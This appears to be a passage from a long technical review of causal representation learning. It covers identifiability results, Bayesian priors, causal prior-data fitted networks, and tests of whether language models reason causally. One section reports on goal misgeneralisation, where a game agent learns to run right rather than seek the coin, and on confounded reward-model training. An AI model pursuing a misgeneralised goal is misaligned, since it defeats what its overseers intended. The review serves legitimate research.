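- The mixing function is smooth and noiseless, and different values of z always produce different observations.
- Each latent variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus normally distributed noise.
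- The learner has one dataset without interventions. Each of the others comes from a perfect intervention that gives a single latent variable a new normal distribution.
- Every latent variable is the target of at least one intervention.

The model is then identifiable up to permutation and scaling. Any other model that meets these assumptions and generates the same datasets has the same number of latent variables. Its variables are the true ones in some order, each multiplied by a nonzero constant, and its causal graph is the true one with the labels reordered. This result doesn't require knowing which variable each intervention targeted. Names such as "brightness" and units of measurement can't be recovered, but prediction doesn't require them.

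It may seem surprising that the learner can manage this without knowing g. The reason is that g changes the probability density of an image by the same factor in every dataset, so it cancels out when we compare two of them. For the first two batches of scans, the log of the density ratio is

ln(p₂(x) / p₁(x)) = −0.69 + 0.375B²

A scan with B = 0 is half as probable in the second batch as in the first, and one with B = 2 is more than twice as probable. A classifier that learns to tell the batches apart as well as possible must therefore compute B² from the pixels, even without brightness labels. When the target has causes of its own, the ratio of the two probabilities also depends on those causes, which gives the learner information about the graph.

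Buchholz and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea. They tested it on computer-drawn images of balls whose coordinates influenced one another, with 25,000 images for each intervention. With five balls, the recovered coordinates had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true ones, compared with 0.31 for a variational autoencoder, a standard network for compressing images.

They also show that none of the assumptions can simply be dropped. If every intervention changes only a variable's noise, any causal graph is compatible with the data. If the interventions are imperfect but change how variables depend on their causes, the learner can identify which variables are upstream of which, but not the full graph. The proof even has to exclude interventions of the form do(Z = z).

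Von Kügelgen and colleagues do not assume linear equations or normal distributions, but they must know the number of latent variables and have, for each one, a pair of environments with two different perfect interventions on it. Twenty latent variables would require at least 40 environments. Their method recovers each variable only up to a reversible transformation, so a learner might find the logarithm of severity instead of severity.

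A laboratory that switches off genes one at a time might come close to meeting such conditions. Hospitals usually won't, because a new scanner is likely to change brightness, contrast and resolution together.

### How much of the work does causality do?

Yao and colleagues argue that these theorems depend less on causal assumptions than they appear to. They prove that a learner can recover a group of latent variables, up to reversible mixing within the group, if its representation satisfies two constraints, neither of which involves causality. The representation must preserve whatever property of the group is known to stay the same and keep all the information about the group. They derive 30 earlier results as special cases.

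They illustrate this with a deliberately nonsensical operation they call a "nintervention". In their simulation, z₁ causes z₂ and z₂ causes z₃. They replaced z₂ with a random number but let z₃ keep responding to the original z₂. This leaves the distributions of z₁ and z₃ unchanged, although it is not an intervention on any causal model of the three variables. A standard method for interventional data still recovered z₁ and z₃, explaining 86% and 87% of their variance, compared with 7% for z₂.

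The method needed a known invariance rather than a real intervention. Yao and colleagues accept that finding the arrows between the variables generally requires causal assumptions. But a designer who wants only a robust predictor may not need the arrows. People also tend to use causal knowledge earlier, when they judge which properties stay the same. For example, we expect a new scanner to leave the distribution of disease severity unchanged because scanners don't affect disease.

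The theorem also requires that no quantity that depends on the changed variables preserve the chosen property by coincidence, and this condition is easy to violate. If the new scanner raises the average of B from 0 to 2 without changing its spread, the quantity (B − 1)² has the same distribution before and after, even though it depends only on brightness. A third scanner with a different average would change that distribution, so the number and variety of environments matter here as they did for invariant prediction.

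Yao and colleagues applied the general recipe to videos of ants. Biologists had exposed some of the ants to a chemical to learn its effect on grooming. People had labelled only some of the videos, so a classifier had to label the rest. If its mistakes differed between the treated and untreated ants, they would bias the estimated effect. With ordinary training, this bias was on average as large as the effect. Adding the V-REx penalty, which discourages unequal errors across videos, reduced the bias to about 20% of the effect in one of the two test designs. Much stronger penalties made the classifier less accurate. This is a real scientific use, but it did not require recovering a causal graph.

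### Robust prediction with less than the true variables

For some purposes, it doesn't matter if the learner finds U and V instead of severity and brightness. S is (U + V)/√2, so any linear prediction from S and B is also a linear prediction from U and V. *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (Sola, Bühlmann and Shen, 2025) uses this fact to extend to nonlinear systems the kind of guarantee that anchor regression gives for bounded shifts.

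They assume that some nonlinear function turns the features into latent variables that form a linear causal model together with the target. Each environment adds a random shift to this model. Their method first trains an autoencoder to find the latent variables up to an affine map, which is a reversible linear mixing plus a constant. It then fits a linear predictor to the result by minimising

R₀ + γ Σₑ ωₑ (Rₑ − R₀)

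Here R₀ is the average squared error in a reference environment without shifts, Rₑ is the error in environment e, and the weights ωₑ add up to one. As in anchor regression, γ = 1 gives ordinary pooled training, and a larger γ protects against larger shifts.

The minimised quantity equals the worst-case error over new shifts whose mean square, in every direction, is at most γ times the weighted average in training. Sola and colleagues also prove that no other predictor, linear or not, has a lower worst-case error. In the proof, they assume that the noise and shifts have normal or similarly shaped distributions, and that the shift's average effect on the target passes only through the latent variables.

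The guarantee doesn't require identifying individual causes or the graph. But like the guarantee for anchor regression, it covers only additive shifts, not changes in the causal model's coefficients.

Sola and colleagues tested the method on single-cell data, predicting the activity of one gene from nine others. They trained on 11,485 unaltered cells and ten environments in which experimenters had altered one of the ten genes, then tested on cells with alterations to other genes. The method generally had lower errors than ERM and invariant risk minimisation, especially with a large γ. The features were already measurements of named genes, so the experiment tests the nonlinear guarantee more than it tests learning from raw data.

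### A test in a light tunnel

Identifiability theorems describe what unlimited data would determine, but a learner has only finite, noisy samples. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) treats learning from such samples as a separate research problem, even when the learner already knows the causal graph and the target of every intervention.

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three methods on a real but very simple device, a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotating polarising filters in between. They set five inputs: the strengths of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. They made some inputs depend on others according to a graph they chose, and checked whether each method could recover the inputs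 from images and other measurements. They also ran the methods on noise-free simulated data.

| Method | Extra information it uses | Simulated data | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues | Interventions on single inputs | Correlation with true inputs 0.89 | Correlation 0.29 |
| Multiview method | Images paired with sensor readings | Recovers colours but not angles | Recovers colours but not angles |
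| CITRIS, a method for time series | Which input changed at each step | Explains 12% of the variance | Explains 9% |

An ordinary network trained with the correct answers recovered all five inputs, so the failures did not come from a lack of information in the images. The multiview method failed on the filter angles even though its sensor readings measured them almost perfectly.

Gamella and colleagues attribute the first method's collapse on real data to noise in the mixing. The theory of Buchholz and colleagues extends to noise that is simply added to the observation, but in the tunnel the lamp's flicker and the sensors' errors interact with the position of the filters. The other two methods also failed on simulated data. The cause is less clear, but it could be the network design or the training procedure, since small implementation choices had large effects. Gamella and colleagues also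 left out a model-selection step used in the original CITRIS work, because it requires the true answers.

The experiment tests only the mixing, because the researchers chose the causal relations between the inputs. They add that success in the tunnel would not have guaranteed success elsewhere. A failure is more informative, because a general-purpose method should be able to handle a setup as simple as a lamp and two filters.

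Good results on some popular benchmarks are also hard to interpret, because a method that recovers the supposedly correct causal graph has not necessarily found anything causal. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed (2026), in *Causal Representation Learning on High-Dimensional Data*, criticise the usual test on real images, which uses photographs of celebrities labelled with four yes-or-no attributes. One of its causal graphs has an arrow from gender to whether the eyes are open. Another implies that age and gender are independent, which they are not in these photographs. One group of researchers had discarded photographs until the data fitted this graph.

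### An experiment at Spotify

The best evidence from a working product comes from a less ambitious method. A music service trains its recommender on records of how people responded to tracks chosen by an earlier version. If that version showed tracks with a certain style of cover mainly to heavy listeners, cover style would predict heavy listening, and a model might rely on it even if covers have no effect on listening. The new recommender has to rank a much wider range of tracks, for which this link may not hold.

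Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*, add a penalty for information of this kind. Let T be a track, Y the listener's response and Z the recorded information about the listener and the session. They look for a representation r(T) that maximises

I(r(T); Y∣Z) − λ I(r(T); Z)

The first term measures how much the representation reveals about the response once the listener is known, and the second measures how much it reveals about the listener. Including cover style would increase the second term without changing the first, so the best representation leaves it out. The predictor can still use Z directly. Felekis and colleagues don't claim to recover the latent causes, and they assume in their proof that Z contains all the relevant confounders.

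If λ is too large, the penalty also removes useful information, because the features people really respond to are correlated with who they are. Felekis and colleagues suggest raising λ as long as accuracy on ordinary held-out data stays close to the original.

The first test of the method used real video users with simulated clicks and a planted misleading feature. The score was the probability that a model ranks a clicked video above one the user ignored. When the planted feature became random, the standard model's score fell from 0.725 to 0.691, while the penalised model's score barely changed, from 0.722 to 0.721.

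In the main experiment, Spotify compared its existing playlist model with a penalised version of the same capacity, on millions of users for two weeks. The two models had performed about equally well offline.

| Measure | Change with the penalty | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks streamed | +0.75% | 0.54% to 0.96% |
| Tracks skipped | −0.61% | −0.74% to −0.47% |
| Minutes played | +0.50% | 0.27% to 0.73% |

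These percentages are small, but Felekis and colleagues say they are comparable to the gain from the complete rebuild that produced the existing model. An offline comparison on the old records could not have shown the benefit, because those records contain the same misleading links as the training data.

The online comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the improvement. It's weaker evidence for the causal explanation, because Spotify did not test a different penalty of similar strength alongside it. Felekis and colleagues also say that Z almost certainly lacked some relevant confounders, so their theorem's assumptions did not hold exactly.

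*Multi-Modal Causal Disentanglement for Multi-Domain Sequential Audio Recommendation* (2026) reports similar gains from a two-week test on NetEase Cloud Music, including 1.0% more listening time for songs and 1.6% more for podcasts. The test added a new source of candidate recommendations to the existing system, so the gains may come from having an extra source rather than from the method's causal design.

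### Goals and reward models

Some AI safety researchers have proposed using causal representations to counter goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a game always puts a coin at the right end of the level and rewards the player for reaching the coin. An agent trained on this game may learn to run to the right, and would ignore a coin placed anywhere else.

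Even if the agent represented the coin and the end of the level as separate variables, every training level would be consistent with either goal. It would still need at least one level in which the coin was somewhere other than the end. Good variables might reduce the number of such levels needed, and under the proposal the agent would request demonstrations in settings designed to distinguish the candidate goals. De Haan and colleagues' imitation learner is a small precedent, since it needed only a few interventions to identify which inputs mattered for driving. Knowing what people want would also not guarantee that the agent pursued it.

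Researchers have taken the idea further for reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and then score a language model's answers during its training. The usual assumption is that a person who sees prompt x prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

where r is the reward and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat the answers as treatments in an experiment and ask when the fitted reward reflects what people actually respond to. A reward model can't learn about every possible text separately, so they assume that a limited number of latent features, such as correctness, tone and length, determine the reward. The data must then contain every combination of these features. If complete answers are almost never short, for instance, the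 model can't learn reliably whether people like completeness or length. This is the same problem as the coin at the end of the level.

They also identify a confounder that they say earlier work on reward models had not addressed: people often write the prompts whose answers they judge. Suppose medical experts prefer a technical answer to a plain one 80% of the time, and everyone else does 30% of the time. If experts write 90% of the specialist questions, the technical answer wins 75% of those comparisons. A reward model will learn to favour technical answers to specialist questions, although a patient who asks such a question would usually prefer the plain answer.

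Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report experiments in which simple reward models fail when such assumptions are violated, and causally inspired training makes them more robust. Randomly assigning prompts to raters during data collection removes the confounding, but experts and patients will still want different answers, so the reward model also needs information about who is asking.

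## Does causal structure reduce dependence on priors?

Most of the guarantees so far depend on assumptions that the data could not fully check, such as which mechanisms differ between two hospitals. These assumptions resemble priors, so it isn't obvious that a learner with a causal model depends less on priors. A causal model does help with base rates, which the learner can replace while keeping the rest of the model. Bayesian priors are a harder case, because the test is whether people who start with different beliefs and see the same records end up agreeing.

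### When data overwhelm the prior

Suppose half the people with an illness take a treatment, and 80% of those who take it recover. Nobody knows why some people take it and others don't, so there may be hidden confounders. What percentage of people would recover if everyone took the treatment?

Let u be the share of untreated people who would have recovered with the treatment. Then

P(recovery∣do(treatment)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × u

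Since u can be anything from 0 to 1, the answer lies between 0.4 and 0.9. More records don't narrow this range, because we never observe how the untreated half would have responded to the treatment.

Two hypothetical analysts have different priors for u and for the recovery rate among the treated. The open-minded one considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely for each. The sceptical one expects both to be about 20%, and is about as sure of this as someone who has already seen ten patients. The table gives their best estimates as the records accumulate.

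| Treated patients seen | Recovery among the treated, open-minded | Recovery among the treated, sceptical | Recovery if everyone were treated, open-minded | Recovery if everyone were treated, sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The analysts soon agree about recovery among the treated. That quantity is identifiable, so enough data will outweigh any prior about it that doesn't rule out the truth. But the analysts will still disagree by 15 percentage points about the effect of treating everyone, however many records of this kind they collect, because that gap comes entirely from their priors about u.

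Now suppose someone had recorded how ill each person was. Half the cases are mild and half severe. Of the mild cases, 80% took the treatment and 95% of those recovered. Of the severe cases, 20% took it and 20% of those recovered. The overall figures are the same as before. If severity is the only confounder, we can average over the two groups:

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.575

The records reveal every number in this formula, so both analysts will converge on 57.5%.

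All of the improvement came from assuming that severity was the only confounder, not from the extra column of data. If there might be other confounders, the recovery rate under treatment is between 0.76 and 0.96 for mild cases and between 0.04 and 0.84 for severe ones. Averaging these bounds gives 0.4 to 0.9, the same range as before.

A randomised trial avoids this assumption. If a coin flip determines who takes the treatment, the two groups differ only by chance, so u equals the recovery rate among the treated. In *Bayesian Causal Inference* (2022), Li, Ding and Mealli note that a randomised experiment is free of confounding by design, while observational data are at best approximately free of it.

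### Graphs that fit equally well

The same problem arises when the unknown is the causal graph. Lungu, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *The relative value of interventional and observational samples*, study two variables with a linear relation and normally distributed noise. Here are two such models:

- X causes Y: X has variance 1, and Y = X + noise with variance 1.
- Y causes X: Y has variance 2, and X = 0.5Y + noise with variance 0.5.

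Both give exactly the same joint distribution. Lungu and colleagues prove that with unlimited observational data, a Bayesian who starts with equal probabilities for the possible graphs will learn that X and Y are connected. But the probability that X causes Y settles at

p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the prior densities that the two graphs assign to the distribution the data came from.

Suppose an analyst's prior for each graph gives the coefficient a standard normal distribution and each variance an exponential distribution with mean one. For the data above, the probability that X causes Y then settles at 69%, even though the prior seems to treat the two directions alike. It would settle there even if Y caused X. If the analyst records Y in units twice as large, which halves every value, the probability settles at 36% instead, although the units have no bearing on which variable is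 the cause. Some priors do give the two directions equal probability, but then the data don't change those probabilities.

A stronger assumption can make the causal direction identifiable. Lungu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that observational data are enough to identify it if the two noise variances are equal. In the original units, only the model in which X causes Y has equal variances. After the change of units, only the reverse model does. An analyst who assumed equal variances would therefore become certain that X causes Y when using the original units, and that Y causes X when using the new ones.

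Interventions quickly show whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Setting X to 2 gives Y an average of 2 if X causes Y, but leaves Y at its usual average of 0 if Y causes X. If X is the cause and the analyst already knows the observational distribution, each such sample typically triples the odds in favour of the true graph, so ten samples multiply the odds by tens of thousands. Lungu and colleagues prove that the remaining doubt shrinks exponentially with the number of samples when the variables are connected, but only as one over the square root of that number when they are unconnected.

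Observational samples can still be useful, even when the intervention is on the cause. If the intervention is small, its effect on Y may be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, and observational data show how large that variation is.

### Are causal assumptions a different kind of knowledge?

In *Bayesianism and Causality, or, Why I Am Only a Half-Bayesian* (2001), Pearl gives three reasons why he became a Bayesian in 1971. He thought that it is silly to ignore what we know, that it is natural to express that knowledge as probabilities, and that accumulating observations will correct errors in our initial probabilities. Thirty years later he still accepted the first reason but doubted the second, and he wrote that the third is false in general. The two analysts who never agree about the treatment are a simple example of errors that more observations don't correct.

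His doubt about the second reason is more controversial. Much of what we know consists of facts such as "mud does not cause rain", which Pearl says the vocabulary of probability cannot express. Mud and rain tend to occur together, and their joint distribution is the same whichever one we call the cause. So no prior over joint distributions can express this fact.

Lattimore and Rohde (2019), in *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule*, reply that ordinary probability can express causal assumptions if the model describes two systems. An analyst draws the causal graph of the system that produced the records, and a copy for the system after the intervention, with the arrows into the treatment removed. The analyst assumes that the intervention changes only the mechanism that sets the treatment, so the two systems share the parameters of every other mechanism. The analyst can then use Bayes'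 theorem to infer the intervention's effect from the records, without the do-calculus.

The test uses a table of 850 cases with two treatments, an outcome and a third variable Z. Treatment 0 looks slightly better overall, but treatment 1 looks better within each group defined by Z.

| Assumption and method | Good outcomes if everyone got treatment 0 | Good outcomes if everyone got treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
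| Z affects treatment and outcome, do-calculus | 0.438 | 0.636 |
| Z affects treatment and outcome, Bayes with uniform priors | 0.439 | 0.630 |
| Treatment affects Z, do-calculus | 0.556 | 0.540 |

The two methods differ by less than 0.01, and more data would eliminate that difference, but switching from one graph to the other reverses the decision even with more data of the same kind.

Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Position: Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, defend the same approach under the slogan "write down the probability of everything". In their main example, people with worse headaches take more aspirin. With the values they use for one graph, people who take a 10% higher dose have headaches that last about 6% longer, but raising someone's dose by 10% would shorten their headache by about 9%. A model that includes both the observed world and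 the world where someone assigns the dose gets both results right. They blame the dispute on the word "statistical", which Pearl's side uses only for associations among observed variables.

The Bayesians seem to be right on the formal point. Pearl's statement is true of a distribution over mud and rain, but not of one that also covers what would happen if someone made mud with a hose. However, his distinction still applies within their models, because data gradually overwhelm the prior over the shared parameters but don't test the decision to share them. Mlodozeniec and colleagues themselves warn that modellers who use a graph only to describe a distribution can choose any graph that implies the same independences, but lose this freedom once the graph also defines interventions.

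In their reply, Mlodozeniec and colleagues also concede that causal notation is useful, though they say it is not necessary. Lattimore and Rohde concede in theirs that researchers used the do-calculus to discover some of the results about hidden confounders, and that it is still unclear how to obtain such results systematically with Bayesian methods.

The distinction matters in practice because Bayesians usually try to use all the information they have. The blog post *More on Pearl's and Rubin's frameworks for causal inference* quotes an example from Pearl about the effect of smoking on people who do and don't wear seat belts. Someone who wants the average effect in the whole population might estimate it in each group and combine the results. Pearl points out that Bayesianism doesn't require this, and that it can fail if the effect within each group isn't identifiable. Similarly, in Lattimore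 and Rohde's table, averaging over the groups defined by Z is right under one graph and wrong under the other.

### Is the graph just a strong prior?

If probability can express causal assumptions, then a causal graph is itself an extreme prior, because a missing arrow gives an effect zero probability, and no data can raise a probability of zero. In the treatment example, an analyst whose graph contains no confounders will conclude that 80% of people would recover if everyone took the treatment. More records will make the analyst more certain of 80%, even though the true answer is 57.5% if the severity figures are correct.

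A more cautious analyst might give that graph a probability of 90% and side with the open-minded analyst for the other 10%. This gives an estimate of 78.5%. The probability of the graph will still be 90% after a million records, because both hypotheses fit the records equally well.

So causal structure still leaves us dependent on priors, because it replaces a prior over numbers with a prior over structure, which the same data may be even less able to correct. This can still be an improvement. Two people with very different guesses about u may both accept that doctors chose patients only by severity, and a critic can challenge that claim by asking the doctors. An experimenter can also make the assumption of no confounding true by randomising, which nobody can do for a guess about u. A causal assumption may also hold at the next hospital even if the recovery rates there are different.

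*Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* separates identifying a causal effect from estimating it. The practitioner first uses knowledge of the field to establish that the effect is identifiable, and estimating it is then a purely statistical problem.

An analyst who can't defend any graph can report a range instead. Assuming a limit on the strength of hidden confounding narrows the range. For example, if u is within 20 points of the 80% recovery rate among the treated, then between 70% and 90% of people would recover if everyone took the treatment. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) trains a network to calculate the ends of such ranges for many datasets. According to the paper, where the effect lies within the range "cannot be learned from the data". When an effect isn't identifiable, reporting the range seems more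 honest than reporting a single estimate, since the range depends only on the data and the stated limit.

### Separate priors for causes and mechanisms

Even a Bayesian who knows the graph has to choose priors for its parameters. The principle of independent mechanisms suggests choosing separate ones for the distribution of the cause, with parameters θ, and for the mechanism, with parameters ψ:

p(θ, ψ) = p(θ) p(ψ)

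*On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* proves that beliefs that start with this form still have it after the learner sees data. When beliefs have this form, the learner can't learn anything about the mechanism from records of the cause alone.

If the prior links a cause to the mechanism that produces its effect, a learner can seem to discover something about the mechanism without ever seeing it work. In the paper's example, the effect equals the cause plus noise. The unknowns are the average of the cause, θ, and the average of the noise, ψ. The prior gives each a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.75 between them. Suppose the learner sees unlimited examples of the cause, whose average is 1, but no effects. The estimate of ψ moves from 0 to 0.75, and its variance falls from 1 to 0.44. All of this apparent knowledge about ψ was already in the prior. If the true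 value of ψ is −1, the learner has become more confident in a less accurate estimate.

The same thing can happen with u in the treatment example. An analyst who believes that treated and untreated people are probably similar will raise their estimate of u when treated people do well. The analyst may think the change came from the data alone, but someone without that belief would learn nothing about u from the same records.

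Bayesian studies of treatment effects commonly give separate priors to the process that decides who gets treated and the process that produces outcomes. Li and colleagues warn that this may look harmless but can have unintended consequences when there are many variables.

Suppose p independent features each influence both the treatment and the outcome, and the prior treats the two sets of coefficients as independent with mean zero. The correlation between the features' total influence on the treatment and their total influence on the outcome is then typically about 1/√p, or 0.01 with 10,000 features. An analyst who thought this prior was neutral has in effect assumed that these features cause almost no confounding.

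### Networks trained on synthetic causal models

Bayesian inference over many possible causal models usually requires a lot of computation for each dataset. Prior-data fitted networks do most of this computation in advance. Developers write a program that generates random causal models and a dataset from each one. They then train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict missing answers in millions of these datasets. The trained network can make predictions for a new table without further training. Its predictions approximate those of Bayesian inference with the data-generating program as the prior. Developers therefore choose the prior and can change it by editing the program.

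TabPFN, the best-known of these networks, is trained on data from structural causal models, but it makes ordinary predictions from tables and doesn't estimate the effects of interventions. A later version, Drift-Resilient TabPFN, trains on causal models whose mechanisms change over time, so that it can predict for later periods. *What LLMs Know but Don't Say* (Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues, 2026) calls this type of prior "powerful but implicit", because users can't inspect or edit what it implies about a particular feature.

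In *TAFFY*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) build distribution shift into the training tables. Half of their synthetic tables mix rows from up to four environments, which they create by shifting or intervening on one causal model. The network doesn't learn which row came from which environment. It had the best average rank among the methods they compared on all 11 groups of benchmarks. They also changed the network's design, so the new prior may not be the only reason for this result. They don't claim that the network identifies causes.

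Other networks estimate causal effects directly, and their designers have dealt with identifiability in two ways. *Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) includes causal models with hidden confounders in the training data. The network receives observational data from each model and learns to predict the results of interventions. On synthetic data, it did about as well as methods given the true graph. When a hidden confounder made the effect unidentifiable, its predictions were suitably uncertain.

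This is the open-minded analyst's approach, with a prior over u that comes from the generating program. The network's uncertainty is right on average over systems drawn from that program, but it will be right for real hospitals only if confounding there is about as common and as strong as in the program. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that performance "critically depends" on how well the prior matches reality, and that they have tested this mainly on synthetic data.

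In *CausalPFN*, Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) allow only systems without hidden confounders. They take a real or synthetic table and use some columns as features and two others as each person's outcomes with and without treatment. They then assign treatment at random, with probabilities that depend only on those features.

Balazadeh and colleagues justify this with a theorem. For almost every system drawn from the prior, the Bayesian estimate converges to the true effect if and only if the prior contains only systems whose effects are identifiable. With enough observational data, a Bayesian can find the group of systems that would produce that data, but can't distinguish between them. If they all have the same effect, the Bayesian will find that too. Otherwise, the estimate remains an average over the group, weighted by the prior. They therefore advise designers to exclude unidentifiable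 systems first, then make the prior as broad as possible.

CausalPFN had the best average rank for estimating individual effects across 310 standard test datasets. But the theorem doesn't show that a real dataset comes from a system without hidden confounders. Balazadeh and colleagues say this assumption can't be tested, and that users still need expert knowledge to decide whether the network is suitable.

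### When the synthetic prior is wrong

Balazadeh and colleagues tested how their network performs when its prior doesn't match the test data. They trained versions of it on systems with either wave-like or polynomial equations. The network's stated ranges contained the true effect at least as often as they should when the test systems were of the same kind, but it was severely overconfident when they were of the other kind. Widening the ranges until they matched the spread of the observed outcomes fixed this in their tests. This can't be expected to reveal a hidden confounder, though, because a network can predict observed outcomes well and still be wrong about the effect of treatment.

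*Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (Mourao, Hajage and colleagues, 2026) independently tested CausalPFN on patients simulated from two real medical datasets, with no hidden confounding by design. It measured how often each method's 95% interval contained the true effect.

| Patients | CausalPFN, pancreas data | Logistic regression, pancreas data | CausalPFN, breast cancer data | Logistic regression, breast cancer data |
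|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76% | 95% | 67% | 94% |
| 500 | 67% | 95% | 70% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 95% | 68% | 95% |

In the pancreas simulation, CausalPFN's average error stayed at about 0.03, half the size of the true effect, as the data grew. Its ranges narrowed, so they missed the true effect more often. A prior's influence on an identifiable quantity should instead fade with more data. Perhaps such patients were too rare in CausalPFN's training data, or the network approximates Bayesian inference poorly. Mourao and colleagues think the way it constructs its ranges also contributed, because correcting for the average error only partly solved the problem. Logistic regression, a much simpler method that adjusted for the same confounders, was more reliable when someone had already supplied the causal assumptions.

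A larger mismatch occurs when the effect is identifiable but requires a different formula. Suppose a hidden confounder affects both treatment and outcome, but the treatment works entirely through a recorded intermediate variable that the confounder doesn't affect. Pearl's rules give a correct formula for this case, called the front-door setting. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) compares several methods in this setting and in the usual one, where the data include every confounder. Its scores appear to be errors, so lower is better.

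| Method | All confounders recorded | Front-door setting |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Do-PFN | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| A method that uses the right formula for the setting | 0.14 | 0.23 |

CausalPFN does much worse outside the setting it trained on. Do-PFN, which has a broader prior, does about equally well in both settings, but it is less accurate than CausalPFN where CausalPFN's assumption holds. The best method in the first column combines a recent version of TabPFN with a standard formula for treatment effects. In that method, the network only makes predictions, and a person chooses the causal formula.

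*Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) criticises existing causal networks for not warning users when an effect is unidentifiable. Do-PFN's wide ranges partly provide this warning, but a range can also be wide because there are few records. A user could add records and see whether the range keeps shrinking, although CausalPFN's results on the pancreas data show that a shrinking range does not prove accuracy.

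A prior that people can read may be easier to correct. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues obtain such a prior from a language model. They give the model the beginning of a sentence about each feature's impact on the outcome and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. The average of this comparison over many wordings becomes the prior mean of the feature's coefficient in a regression, and the variation between wordings becomes the prior standard deviation. An expert can then inspect and change the prior for each coefficient.

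They tested this on 15 datasets after removing certain categories or ranges of values from the training data. On average, the priors recovered 42% of the accuracy that the regressions lost through this covariate shift. Here, greater dependence on a prior made the predictions more robust because the prior contained information about the features that the remaining data lacked.

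## Do language models use causal structure or training associations?

The priors that made those regressions more accurate were associations that a language model had learned from its training text. The same associations cause errors when a model applies them to a case they don't fit. A model that can also reason from the causal structure of the case can correct them, but researchers have argued since 2023 about whether language models reason from causal structure.

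Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) provided the best early evidence that language models use causal structure. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) credits them with showing that the models could beat existing methods on standard causal benchmarks and answer 92% of counterfactual questions correctly. Also in 2023, Zečević and colleagues called the models "causal parrots". *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) summarises this criticism as the hypothesis that models repeat memorised correlations and don't reason over a causal model.

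A model could get the same benchmark score by using causal structure or by relying on associations from training. CLadder, a benchmark from 2023, has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions on Pearl's three levels of causation, each generated from a structural causal model with stated probabilities. GPT-4 got 62% right and the older LLaMA got 44%. GPT-4 might have been better at causal inference, or it might just have known more about the topics in the questions, such as smoking and cancer.

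### Keeping the structure and changing the content

One CLadder question gives these figures for a group of patients:

| | Not assigned the drug | Assigned the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Has low cholesterol | 71% | 76% |
| Has a sister | 48% | 8% |

One example question is whether having a sister increases the chance of low cholesterol. This looks like an instrumental-variables problem, in which an assignment affects cholesterol only by changing who has a sister. The assignment lowers the share of patients with a sister by 40 percentage points and raises the share with low cholesterol by 5. Having a sister therefore changes the chance of low cholesterol by 0.05 / (−0.40), or −12.5 percentage points, so the answer is no. But someone who ignored the figures and knew that sisters don't affect cholesterol would also answer no.

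Researchers can separate the calculation from common sense in two ways. They can replace "having a sister" and "low cholesterol" with X and Y, so that common sense is no help. Or they can swap the two cholesterol figures, which makes the effect +12.5 points and the right answer yes, while the common-sense answer is still no. Pearl's prediction that ChatGPT would solve the firing-squad puzzle but not a version about inoculations was an informal test of the first kind. The second kind is more informative about robustness, because a training association does the most damage when it favors the wrong answer.

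The main studies of 2026 used variants of these two tests. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. None of the studies included the strongest models of late 2026, and failures of smaller or older models are poor evidence about the strongest ones.

### Meaningless names

Yu and Zhou replaced the variable names in three benchmarks with placeholders such as X₁. Two of the benchmarks, CRASS and e-CARE, ask multiple-choice questions about everyday causes and counterfactuals. The researchers tested five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, from the Phi, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, and nine larger models, including Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2.

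| Questions | Models | Accuracy, original names | Accuracy, placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, observation | Five smaller | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| CLadder, intervention | Five smaller | 61.8% | 54.2% |
| CLadder, counterfactual | Five smaller | 56.0% | 53.4% |
| CLadder, intervention | Nine larger | 64.2% | 57.5% |
| CRASS | Nine larger | 91.6% | 62.0% |
| e-CARE | Nine larger | 81.1% | 63.0% |

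Without the names, the smaller models lost most of their advantage over guessing on the interventional questions. They lost the most on subjects where people have strong causal beliefs, such as vaccines (21 points) and smoking (12 points), but improved on questions about water. We would expect this if they were partly relying on training associations.

Accuracy didn't drop on observational questions, which Yu and Zhou take as evidence that placeholders don't simply make every question harder. But the smaller models were already guessing on those questions, so their accuracy had no room to fall. The same problem affects their other control, a set of CLadder questions that use made-up words from the start. Renaming made no difference to accuracy on these questions, but the models that gave varied answers to them also scored near chance.

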